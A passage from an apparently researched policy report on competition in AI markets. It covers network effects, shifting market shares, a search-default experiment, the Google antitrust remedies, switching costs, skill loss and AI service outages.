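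Korinek and Vipra are less sure about user data, which they say is not the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind, if the benefit of more data falls quickly enough. Farronato and her co-authors say a conversation is harder to learn from than a click. A click on the third search result shows fairly clearly what the person preferred, whereas someone who stops replying to a chatbot may be satisfied or have given up. None of these works measures how much a leading model has gained from its users. The gain could be larger in specialised business uses, where Chan and colleagues expect providers to get data that their competitors cannot.

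Korinek and Vipra describe another kind of feedback that older platforms did not have. A company with a better model can use it to write code and do research for the next one. If progress does not become too difficult too quickly, the leader could pull further ahead without needing more users. The changes of leader through 2025 suggest this had not happened by then, but they are weak evidence about the future because the feedback becomes stronger as models do more of the research.

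### Developer tools and bundling

The direct network effect in AI is weak, as ICLE pointed out, and probably close to or below the 0.02 case in the tipping example. An indirect effect is more plausible. In the first year after OpenAI let others build customised versions of ChatGPT, people built more than a hundred thousand, some linked to outside services such as travel planners. Korinek and Vipra saw this as a possible first step towards a platform where users and developers attract each other.

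Nvidia already benefits from something similar in chips. Developers have built many tools around CUDA, the software through which AI models use Nvidia's processors. To use another company's processors, they would have to replace or adapt those tools. Tools for AI models have been easier to copy. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to other software, within months. A developer who connects a program through a shared standard can offer it to users of several assistants, so the largest assistant gains less advantage.

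Bundling can favour a large firm even without a network effect. Three-quarters of internet users adopted Netscape's browser within four months of its launch in 1994, but Netscape lost the market after Microsoft supplied Internet Explorer free with Windows. Google has likewise added Gemini to its search engine, its Chrome browser and its Android phone software, and Microsoft has added Copilot to Windows and Office.

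Chan and colleagues expect a less one-sided result in AI than in browsers. Browsers all did much the same job, so people had little reason to use more than one, whereas one AI product may be better at coding and another at summarising documents.

### Changes of leader and falling prices

The best evidence against tipping is how often the leaders have changed. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. It measured each company's share of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Anthropic's share reached 50% in early 2025, Google's passed 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took the lead after releasing a cheap coding model in August. None of the ten most-used models in December existed in February.

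In a market with strong network effects, a provider with half of all users should be hard to displace. Anthropic had that share and lost it within months. But not all of its customers left quickly. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the previous version fell by nearly as much as use of the new one rose, while use of other companies' models hardly changed. A new leading model therefore does not always mean customers have changed provider.

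The OECD also found that the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026. Over about three years, the number offering the best performance available at some price point rose from two to eight, and a model usually held that position for only a few months.

AI prices have fallen sharply, though the size of the drop depends on what is being priced. The OECD's quality-adjusted index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price that developers paid per token stayed roughly level during 2025, because they kept moving to better models. Bills can even rise, since an agent uses far more tokens on a task than a chatbot uses to answer a question.

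Low prices alone do not show that a market will stay competitive. Korinek and Vipra point out that in many earlier digital markets, firms also competed fiercely and lost heavily for years in the hope of being the one that survived. The changes of leader fit that pattern less well than the low prices do, because they suggest that gaining users has not yet made a provider much harder to beat.

### How many people really use several models

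Farronato and her co-authors surveyed 323 business leaders in May 2025. Nearly 90% said their organisations used generative AI, and most reported using several tools, such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini. Fradkin (2025) likewise found in *Demand for LLMs* that apps on OpenRouter commonly used more than one model at a time.

Records of actual use show less variety. On Microsoft's cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using several models in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of those firms still sent over 90% of their requests to a single model, so they seem to have been trying out alternatives more than relying on them. OpenAI's models were also the only ones widely used on the service at the time, so a firm using several models may still have had only one provider. Among consumers, Chan and colleagues cite a February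 2026 report that only one in five AI users uses more than one app.

A firm that tests a second model knows it has an alternative, which helps keep its main supplier's price down. Testing does less to keep the second provider in business, because occasional tests bring in little revenue.

### User numbers and market shares

No single figure shows how the market is divided. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and Google's parent company reported more than 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app. Both counts are over a year old, and they are not directly comparable. A monthly count includes people who open an app only once a month, most of whom a weekly count would miss, and people who use both products are counted in both figures.

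Korinek and Vipra give OpenAI 39% of the market by spending at the end of 2023, Microsoft 30% for products that ran on OpenAI's models, and Google 7%. These shares leave out people who use free versions. Anthropic's standing varies most with the measure. It was too small to have its own entry in the spending chart, but a little over a year later its models handled half the tokens on OpenRouter.

OpenRouter's figures cover only a small share of the market for running models, just under 1% by Nagle and Yue's (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Its customers are mostly young software companies, and its purpose is to make switching easy, so its figures probably overstate how readily a bank or a hospital would change provider.

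How use is divided among providers also depends on the task, so a market with many providers overall can still leave people in one line of work with few that suit them. Akimitsu's concentration score for the use of leading models in 2026 is about 1,150, which is what nearly nine equal firms would produce. But Demirer and colleagues found scores between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing on OpenRouter in 2025, equivalent to two or three equal firms, and a score close to 8,000 for translation.

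### Which layers tend towards few providers

The tendency toward one or a few providers is strongest in chips. Designing and making them involves high fixed costs and long development times, manufacturers improve with experience, and Nvidia's CUDA software adds an indirect network effect. The OECD puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, at 90% in 2023. Cloud computing also has large economies of scale, but it still has room for several big firms.

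A small group of companies will probably make the most capable models, because few can afford to train them. On OpenRouter, the number of companies offering models that only they or their partners can run stayed at ten from April to December 2025. No evidence so far suggests that the group must shrink to one, unless a company's own models help it improve much faster than its rivals can.

The business of running open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and operate, shows no such tendency. The number of companies on OpenRouter that run models for others rose from 27 to 90 in about a year, mostly to serve open-weight models, and some of these models are available from more than 20 companies. Many firms also offer specialised applications. Farronato and her co-authors counted about 1,600 active in 2025.

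General-purpose assistants and agents are harder to classify, because a new company can start one fairly easily but must then compete with firms that bundle theirs with other products. Agents could also gain the network effect that chatbots lack. If shops and public offices connected only to the agents with the most users, those agents could do more, and a better agent with few users would be in the same position as the entrant worth 12.

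## How defaults and paid placement direct users to one provider

Bundling works partly because the bundled product is often the default, the option a user gets without choosing, and many people never change their defaults.

People keep a default for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Some never think about it. Tech Policy Press' *Google Search Antitrust Ruling Is a Triumph for Behavioral Economics* describes a 2015 study in which researchers secretly changed the search engine on 26 people's iPhones from Google to Bing, and 12 of them did not notice. Others would like to switch but find the settings too much trouble. Others have a low opinion of the alternatives, perhaps because they have never used one. Some prefer the default and would have chosen it anyway.

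A table of market shares doesn't distinguish people who never thought about switching from those who found it too much trouble or those who wrongly believe the other products are bad. A choice screen, which makes people pick a product from a list, would help the first two groups but not the third.

### Paying people to try Bing

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) separated these reasons with an experiment on American desktop users. In March and April 2024, the 2,354 participants installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The results cover the 1,461 who searched regularly, used one search engine consistently and kept the extension for two months. They all used either Google's Chrome browser, where Google is the default search engine, or Microsoft's Edge, where Bing is the default. About 96% searched with Google.

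The researchers divided the Google users at random. A control group of 52 learned how to change their bookmarks, which had no effect on how they searched. An "active choice" group of 149 had to choose a default search engine and then received step-by-step help to set it. This raised Bing's share of their searches from 0.7% to just 1.9%. It seems that very few of them had wanted to use Bing but hadn't got round to switching.

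A much larger "switch bonus" group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then made the same active choice. While the offer lasted, Bing had 31% of searches among people offered $1, 64% among those offered $10 and 74% among those offered $25. A third of the people who switched for $10 chose to keep Bing after the offer ended.

People willing to take the money may have liked Bing more to begin with, so a fairer comparison is between whole groups, including those who turned the offer down. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22% of searches in the switch bonus group and 2.5% in the active choice group. Both groups had made a free choice with the same help, but many people in the switch bonus group had first used Bing for two weeks. Of those who stayed with Bing and were later asked why, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used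 to it.

The last group, of 136 people, could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody reminded them to change back afterward. Bing had 73% of their searches during the two days, 50% a week after the start and about 40% from the fourth week on. This group kept nearly twice as much of its searching on Bing as the switch bonus group, which had been paid to use Bing for longer. Among those still using Bing at the end, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

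The experiment also included a few Bing users. Asking 32 of them to choose a default raised Google's share of their searches from 3.8% to 18%. Paying others to try Google first made no clear difference, probably because they already knew Google well enough. These groups were too small for precise estimates.

### Why so few switched and so many stayed

It may seem odd that hardly anyone chose Bing when asked, yet so many kept it after a two-day trial. Allcott and colleagues explain both results with a model of how people choose. When Google is the default, a person moves to Bing only if they pay attention to the choice and think Bing is better by enough to justify the effort. In simplified form:

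*Bing's share = (1 − φ) × S(how much better Bing seems − effort of switching)*

Here φ is the fraction of people who never pay attention, and *S* is the fraction of everyone else who would choose Bing. The researchers estimated φ at 34% and the effort of switching at less than half a cent per fortnight.

They also estimated that if all Chrome users had to choose a search engine, only 2.7% would choose Bing, given what they believe about it. If they had all tried Bing first, 18% would choose it. But with Google as the default, a third of users never consider which search engine to use, so trying Bing would bring its share to only about 12% (0.66 × 18%).

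Suppose Bing is the default. The inattentive third stay with it, as do the 12% who pay attention and prefer it, giving Bing about 46% of the market. With Google as the default and no trial, Bing has 1.3%. Market shares can therefore differ greatly even when the users and products are the same. Inattention has little effect on market share while people have the default they think they want, but a large effect once someone changes that default.

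Small changes of opinion can also have large effects. According to the model, the typical Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and experience with Bing lowers that by only 21 cents. But many people are nearly indifferent between Google and Bing, so 21 cents is enough to change their choice. Others strongly prefer Google and turned down even $25.

The researchers tested how much the quality of results mattered by reversing the order of Bing's links for some participants without telling them. These participants rated Bing lower than others did, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance, though the true fall could be as large as 9 points. The ratings also suggest that Bing had a poor reputation. Before trying it, Google users expected its links to be almost as unhelpful as participants found the reversed links.

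### What a change of default would do

Allcott and colleagues used the model to estimate the effect of several policies on the American desktop market, counting only Google and Bing. The last column of the table shows how much users benefit from having a search engine that suits them better. It leaves out any effect on advertising prices or on how much the companies invest.

| Change | Google's share | Gain or loss per user per year |
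|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | |
| Everyone pays attention, knows both products and can switch without effort | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Everyone makes an active choice, on Chrome and Edge | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Choice screen on Chrome only | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default on both browsers | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, followed by a choice screen on Chrome | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
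| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

Google would still have about three-quarters of the market if everyone were attentive and well informed, so much of its lead reflects real preference. If Chrome and Edge both made users choose a search engine, Google's share would rise slightly, because more Edge users would switch to Google than Chrome users to Bing. Users would benefit, although the market would become no less concentrated.

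Making Bing the default everywhere would reduce Google's share the most, but it would leave many inattentive people with a search engine they like much less. Giving them a choice after two weeks avoids most of that harm. Allcott and colleagues accept that such a policy would be hard to carry out, and it would require a regulator to decide which rival everyone should try.

In the model, sharing Google's data with Bing has almost no effect. The researchers estimated from Bing's records that access to the data would raise the chance that a user clicks Bing's top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. People who never use Bing would not notice the improvement. The estimate supports the view that the benefits of user data level off, but it is the least certain part of the work because it relies on strong assumptions and on searches that were new to Bing.

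Some economic theory gives learning from data a larger role. In *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, Hovenkamp (2024) models search engines that improve with use, so a default can help the leading company both keep users and improve its product. *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* adds that a choice screen can help users now but weaken competition later, because the weaker company gets less use to learn from. If the estimates from Bing are right, that danger is small in search, but it could be greater for a product that learns more from each user.

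### Choice screens on phones and in other countries

The experiment covered only desktop computers, and switching may take more effort on a phone. Its participants were also younger and better educated than American adults in general. Evidence from real choice screens and default changes is therefore a useful check. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) studied measures against Google's defaults in three places. The measures reduced Google's share by less than 1 percentage point in the European Economic Area, close to what Allcott and colleagues predict for a choice screen on Chrome, and by more than 10 points in Russia and Turkey.

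Decarolis and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how many users each measure reached and to local conditions. In Russia, one likely reason is that people already knew Yandex, a Russian search engine. A choice screen can work much better when it includes a familiar rival.

Browsers may be another such case. Takshashila's *Browser Choice vs Defaults* (2026) describes research by Jesper Akesson and colleagues on the browser choice screens that phones show under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Many people who saw one did not stay with the browser already on their phone.

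*Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, sets out an experiment that addresses some of the gaps. It has six groups on desktop computers and nine on iPhones. Some iPhone users choose from a list of Google, Yahoo, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Ecosia. Others see the same list with Google at the bottom or left out. For another group, a small program on the phone sets the default to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promotes itself on privacy. The researchers later check whether people have kept the change, and ask them before and after how good they think each search engine is.

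Leaving Google off the list makes people use something else, as the payments did in the earlier experiment. If many keep using the alternative after Google is available again, that would show that trying a rival matters on phones too. If they go straight back, either their preference for Google is stronger or Allcott's desktop users were unusual. The paper describes the design and was written before there were results.

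### Why Google pays for a position most people would give it

Allcott and colleagues cite court findings that Google spends $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices. This spending could still make sense if nearly everyone would choose Google anyway, because if Google stopped paying, the device maker might sell the default position to Bing. Google could then lose far more users than it would if people picked a search engine from a choice screen.

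Suppose a browser has 100 users and each would bring Google $10 a year in advertising. The estimates for Chrome suggest that Google keeps about 99 of them if it is the default and about 54 if Bing is. Being the default therefore brings Google about 45 more users, worth about $450 a year. If Microsoft earns only $6 a year from each Bing user, those 45 users are worth $270 to Microsoft. Google can outbid Microsoft by paying slightly more than $270, and the browser's owner has good reason to accept.

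Users have little say in which search engine wins a paid default placement. Google could outbid Microsoft because its search engine is better, because it is better at selling advertisements, or because it already has more advertisers. The payment also keeps users from trying Bing and finding out whether they like it.

The US government sued Google over these agreements in 2020. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements beside search results. According to the Department of Justice, Google had handled about 90% of American searches for years. The agreements made Google the default search engine on billions of devices and, in many cases, barred device makers from installing a competitor.

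Google argues in its *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026) that it won a fair contest. It points out that it already handled 80% of American searches in 2009, before any of the conduct at issue. Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, each wanted a single default and chose Google for its quality and the advertising revenue it would share with them. The court itself found that Apple considered Bing "inferior" and "horrible at monetizing advertising". Apple and Mozilla could still promote other search engines, and did. Google also argues that there is no evidence that either would have chosen a rival without the agreements.

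The experiment supports part of this. Before it began, 61% of Google users rated Google "a lot better" than Bing, and almost all kept Google when asked to choose. But most were comparing a product they used every day with one they hardly knew, and many changed their minds after trying Bing. Apple's preference is better informed because its engineers could test both search engines. Apple was also being paid, though, and its judgment about which deal would earn the most is weak evidence of which search engine its customers would choose after using both.

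The two sides also disagree about what the government has to prove. Judge Mehta asked whether the agreements seemed capable of helping Google keep its monopoly. Google's lawyers say a better product could do that too, and that the court should have asked whether Google prevented anyone from choosing a better offer. If the appeals court agrees with Google, what Apple would have done without the payments will matter much more, and the experiment did not test that.

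### A one-year limit on default deals

In September 2025 Judge Mehta barred Google from making exclusive agreements to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google may no longer require a phone maker to install one of these products in order to license another. It also may not make payments conditional on a partner keeping one of them in place for more than a year, or stop a partner from offering a competing search engine, browser or generative AI product. Google must share some search data with certain competitors and let them use its search results and advertisements while they build their own.

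The judge's final ruling, in December 2025, required Google to renegotiate annually any contract that makes its search engine or AI app the default, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reported. He did not ban payments for default positions.

A yearly contest gives competitors more chances to bid, but in the example above Google would win the position every year. The limit could matter more for AI, where a new company might have plenty of money and a product that phone makers want. The right to install a competing AI product beside Google's may matter at least as much, because it could lead people to try both.

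Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for the ruling to be put on hold. The government and the states appealed the decision not to ban payments. They argue that Judge Mehta never determined whether a ban was necessary to restore competition, and that "a competitive window may close" while Google can keep paying (July brief, quoted in MLex, 2026). In October, the states said that without a ban Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

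The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on October 21. Both sides had asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Meanwhile, they are arguing over how to carry out the existing remedies. Google also wants the appeals court to rule that AI companies have no right to its search data or results.

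The effect of a payment ban is hard to predict because it depends on Apple's choice of default as much as on how users respond to a new one. Allcott and colleagues assume that Bing would probably buy the default positions if Google could not. This is the case in the table where Google's share falls to about 50% and users lose most. But Apple might keep Google as the default without payment if it thinks Google is best. Google would then keep the same users and save billions of dollars.

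### Gemini inside Siri and above the search results

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Google's Gemini models would be the basis for the next generation of Apple's models, including those behind its assistant, Siri. Google pays Apple to put its search engine in front of iPhone users, but in the Gemini deal Google supplies a component, and users still talk to Siri.

That gives Google a weaker hold on users than a search default does. Someone who likes the new Siri may not know that Gemini is involved, so the experience does little to improve Gemini's reputation. Apple controls the default and decides who can supply it, so it could move to another model without asking its customers to change anything. If the new model worked as well, many might not notice. Still, people may now depend on Google's models whether they choose an iPhone or an Android phone. Marciniak warned about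 this kind of hidden common supplier.

The court's remedies cover agreements to distribute the Gemini app. They apply less clearly when another company offers a Gemini model under its own name, because there is no Google app for a competitor to replace.

Google needs no agreement to promote AI in its own search engine. For many searches, it places an AI-written answer above the usual links. Publishers object because fewer people then visit their sites, but the answers also introduce Google's AI to people who came to search for something else and have never chosen an AI product. The experiment suggests that this exposure can be valuable, and Google gets it without the payments Bing needed to gain users. A choice screen for search engines would reduce this exposure only if it led people to leave Google Search.

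### Opening phones to other assistants

In July 2026 the European Commission specified, under the Digital Markets Act, the access to Android that Google must give rival assistants. Bing did not need such access, because anyone can use it fully by opening a web page. But an assistant may need the phone's permission to respond to a spoken command or act inside another app. Without that permission, it is less useful than the phone maker's own assistant, and people who try both will have good reason to prefer the built-in one.

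Access is therefore likely to matter more for assistants than data sharing does for search. Users may never notice that Bing's top link has become slightly more reliable, but they will notice whether an assistant can send a message. Access still won't lead people to switch if they never think about changing assistant or assume the others are bad. If a third of phone owners are as inattentive as the desktop users in the experiment, they will stay with the built-in assistant however good its rivals become.

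The United Kingdom's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, began consulting on Google's defaults and choice screens in January 2026 with *User Choice Conduct Requirement* (2026). The UK has proposed including AI assistants alongside search engines on choice screens.

The design of the choice screen can make some difference. In its response to the British plans, DuckDuckGo reported that people selected it about 40% more often on a newer version of Google's choice screen than on the older Android version, in countries where its name is about as well known as in Britain. DuckDuckGo has an interest in the outcome, and the absolute increase may still be small. If 1% of people chose it before, a 40% increase would bring that to 1.4%.

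The effect of a choice screen for assistants will probably depend on which ones people already know. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users before this proposal, so its starting position would be closer to Yandex's in Russia than to Bing's in America. It could gain many users on phones where Gemini is the default. A new assistant that few people have heard of would gain much less, even if it were better. The screen could therefore weaken Google's position without helping newcomers much.

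People who see a choice screen while setting up a phone have to compare products they may never have used. Regulators could require the screen to appear again after a few weeks, with an easy way to try another assistant in between. In the search experiment, combining a trial with a choice led far more people to switch than choice alone, but the participants had been paid to take part. Without payment, many might not bother with the trial.

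## How leaving becomes costly and alternatives disappear

Allcott and colleagues found that switching costs, the one-off costs of moving from one provider to another, are almost zero for search engines. They are much larger for people who have built up years of records, habits or software around a product.

Suppose a small firm would spend $200 in staff time switching to a rival's software, and it plans three years ahead. Switching is worthwhile only if the rival's offer is worth over $200 more during those three years, or about $67 a year. The current provider can therefore charge up to about $67 a year more than an equally good rival, or offer a service worth that much less at the same price, without losing the firm.

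The current provider is even safer when the firm expects to use the rival for a shorter time. If the firm expects another product to overtake the rival in six months, the rival has to be worth $200 extra within those six months, a rate of $400 a year. When the leading AI model changes often, each switch can therefore be less worthwhile, unless the firm keeps several models connected at once.

Switching costs do not always leave customers worse off overall. A provider that expects to collect an extra $67 a year from each customer may offer new customers a discount of up to $200. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites the economists Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro for this "invest then harvest" pattern. Customers lose when they did not foresee how the provider would later profit from their switching costs, or when it does so by providing worse service that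 no discount made up for.

In Burnat and Davidson's own safety model, a company adopts an AI system and decides how closely to check it for harm. If the checks produce evidence, the company can recover part of its loss. That share is *δ*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the switching cost and *δ* is the share it could recover if leaving were free. With *δ* at 1, a company with a switching cost of 1 recovers half, while one with a switching cost of 9 recovers a tenth and has little reason to keep checking. Fewer checks mean less evidence for regulators, so the vendor spends less on preventing harm. In their example, raising the switching cost from 1 to 9 raises the probability of harm from 27% to 37%. They chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not measure them.

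### How alternatives decay

A user's next-best option can also get worse because other people stop using it. Suppose a town hall spends $50,000 a year on a counter where residents can file forms on paper. With 10,000 visits a year, the counter costs $5 a visit. If all but 500 of those visits move to an app, it costs $100 a visit, and the council will probably close it, even though some residents still prefer it.

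Skills decay in a similar way. Clerks who no longer handle paper forms forget the procedure, and the council stops training new ones. Reopening the counter would then cost far more than keeping it open would have. Finally, a rule can make the app the only accepted way to file.

Each of these changes raises the bypass cost. If nobody clears the ford beside the toll bridge because so few farmers use it, the detour may cost them 40 instead of 15 a few years later, and the bridge owner can raise the toll to match.

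### Credit ratings in American law

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. John Moody began publishing ratings of American railway bonds in 1909, and investors were free to ignore them. In 1936, bank regulators barred banks from holding bonds rated speculative in recognised rating manuals.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, went further in 1975. It let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings, provided the ratings came from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". The SEC immediately gave that status to Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, but published no criteria for other firms to earn it. Other regulators then adopted the same category. The economist Lawrence White found in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) that the SEC admitted only four more firms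 over the next 25 years, and that mergers had reduced the total to three again by the end of 2000.

An investor could now think an agency's analysis was poor and still need its rating to satisfy a regulator. Borrowers, who by then paid for most ratings, needed them to reach those investors. Investors also had less reason to pay their own analysts, since a regulator would not accept the analysts' conclusions in place of a rating.

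The agencies kept this position after one of the worst failures in their history. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

Congress tried to end the dependence with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gave every federal agency a year to find where its regulations relied on ratings and to substitute another standard. The work took far longer, partly because regulators had to find a substitute that thousands of firms could apply consistently. The SEC removed ratings from its capital rule for brokers in 2013, from its main rule for money market funds in 2015, and from its rules on trading around new securities issues only in 2023.

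One part of the act failed almost immediately. It exposed rating agencies to lawsuits if bond issuers quoted the agencies' ratings in offering documents, so the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. But SEC rules required those documents to include ratings for many bonds backed by car loans and similar debts, so issuers could not legally sell new bonds of this kind. On July 22, 2010, a day after the act became law, the SEC told Ford's lending company that it would not enforce the requirement. It later extended that promise indefinitely.

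The same three agencies still account for more than 90% of outstanding ratings from registered agencies, partly because a familiar scale lets investors compare thousands of bonds quickly. But pension funds and bond index providers also wrote ratings into their own contracts and guidelines, which Congress did not change. Repealing a rule also did not create the analysts and rival agencies that might have existed without it. A rule requiring hospitals to have a named AI system read every scan could similarly leave them with few alternatives even after its repeal.

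### Stored memory and connected accounts

AI assistants get harder to leave as they collect more information about their users. Buttle (2025), in *Publishers will lose out if generative AI becomes another duopoly*, compares an AI assistant to a personal assistant whom an executive keeps for decades because the assistant knows the executive's colleagues, habits and favourite restaurants. In Buttle's view, Google and OpenAI added memory and access to users' search history partly to create switching costs, because the underlying models were becoming cheap and interchangeable.

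Buttle points to phones as a precedent. The UK's competition regulator found that among recent phone buyers, only 8% of iPhone users had switched from Android, and 5% of Android users had switched from iPhone. Those figures include people who stayed because they liked their phone, so they do not measure how many felt stuck. Buttle writes for publishers, who would like more AI companies bidding for their articles.

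In Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, the software entrepreneur Alex Komoroske accepts that a few companies may end up making the models. He objects to those companies also storing each user's personal history, because having both in one place ties the user to one company. If people kept their history somewhere else, they could take it with them when they changed models. Komoroske's company has an interest in that arrangement, and neither he nor Buttle measures how much a stored history keeps people from leaving. Its effect may level off as the history grows, since a restaurant preference from three years ago is less useful than one from last week.

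Having to reconnect accounts also makes it harder to switch agents. An agent that books travel and pays bills needs permission to use its owner's email, calendar, bank and shopping accounts, and those permissions can't be transferred to a new agent. If someone has connected 15 accounts and each takes ten minutes to reconnect, switching takes two and a half hours, even if the new agent has all the information the old one had. During the switch, the person may also have to trust a second company with access to all of those accounts.

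### Company workflows and tests

Connecting to another model is often the easiest part of switching. Burnat and Davidson list what makes the rest expensive: workflows, prompt libraries, other software that uses the model's output, and fine-tuning (training a model further on a company's own examples). For example, a prompt that makes one model reliably return a table may make another add a paragraph of commentary that the next program cannot read.

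Evaluations, the tests a company uses to check a model's work, also make switching models harder. Suppose an insurer has written hundreds of tests because its current model sometimes misreads dates on claims. A new model may read every date correctly but overlook exclusions in the policy. It would pass the old tests, but the insurer would still have to find its mistakes and write new tests before trusting it with customers.

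Staying with a provider also costs money, because providers retire old models and customers then have to test the replacements. If moving to the same provider's next version costs $80 and moving to a rival costs $200, leaving costs an extra $120, or $40 a year over three years. The cheaper upgrade may help explain why users of an older Claude model on OpenRouter mostly moved to the newer Claude.

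### Loss of human skill

Doing the work without AI is another alternative, but the ability to do so can also decline. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors then did some examinations with it and others without, depending on the date.

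The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, during unaided examinations in the three months before and after the AI was introduced. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

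The study was observational, so something else that changed that winter could explain the result. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including 734 with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the earlier rate without AI. AI normally helps doctors find more, so this suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed as well. Three months is too short to tell whether doctors had lost a skill or had temporarily become less attentive.

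If the whole fall were a loss of skill, however, it would show how dependence can grow without the product getting any better. A hospital deciding whether to keep the AI would compare 25.3% with it to 22.4% without it and keep paying for it, even though its doctors had found more on their own before the AI arrived.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, carried out at Anthropic, on whether people who use AI acquire a skill in the first place. Fifty-two software developers completed tasks with a programming library they had not used before. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without averaged 67%. The AI group finished slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance. Participants who asked the AI to explain things tended to score better than those who mainly had it write the code. The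 quiz tested a new library shortly after the tasks, so it does not show whether developers forget what they already know. The result suggests that a firm could keep its experienced staff and still run short of people who can work without AI once those staff retire.

### Tools that make leaving easier

Switching is getting easier in some ways. Google, DeepSeek and other providers accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so a developer can sometimes change models by editing a few lines of code. Routing software such as LiteLLM translates requests for many providers and can send a request to a second model if the first fails. A company that uses Anthropic's shared standard to connect models to other programs may also be able to keep those connections when it changes models.

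Memory has become easier to move as well. In early 2026, Anthropic introduced a way to bring memories into Claude from another assistant. The user pastes in a prepared request for the old assistant to list what it has stored, then copies the answer into Claude. This moves a summary of facts and preferences but not account permissions, and it misses anything the old assistant leaves out. Portability rules could require companies to hand over more.

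Routing software and shared formats help companies connect to a model much more than they help them find out whether it does the job well. That fits the records from Microsoft's cloud service, where most firms that used several models still relied heavily on one. A company that has already tested a second model on its own work could switch within hours, while one that has only installed the routing software might need months.

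### Outages in 2025 and 2026

An alternative that would take a year to arrange doesn't help users during an outage. On June 10, 2025, a routine update disconnected many of the servers that run ChatGPT, and the service was impaired for more than ten hours. Competing assistants still worked, so people who only wanted an answer could use one of those, but companies whose software could send requests only to OpenAI had to wait.

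Other failures made several alternatives unavailable at once. On October 20, 2025, two automated programs at Amazon's cloud service interfered with each other and erased the internet address of an important database in Virginia. The resulting problems lasted about 15 hours and affected products as different as Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and Perplexity's AI search engine. On November 18, an oversized configuration file crashed software at Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up traffic for many websites. For several hours, many people could reach neither ChatGPT nor Claude. For them, Claude could not serve as a backup for ChatGPT, because both relied on Cloudflare.

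In 2026, a government restriction cut users off from two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected to reactivate them once the Commerce Department gave permission. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* described the dispute as lasting weeks. Customers that had built a product around either model could have waited out an outage of a few hours, but in this case they needed a substitute.

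Financial regulators already treat such dependence as a risk. British rules require banks and similar firms to set a limit on how long each important service may be disrupted, and to show they can stay within it. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that many firms check whether an AI system is fair and accurate but not whether they could replace it. Shelby proposes that firms rank their AI systems by how much depends on each one and how hard it is to replace, and prepare fallbacks.

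Shelby also describes a failure that would not set off an outage alarm. A provider may change a model so that it still answers on time but makes more mistakes in a particular job, such as judging loan applications. Staff who no longer judge applications themselves are less likely to notice the mistakes.

### Removing Claude from the US military

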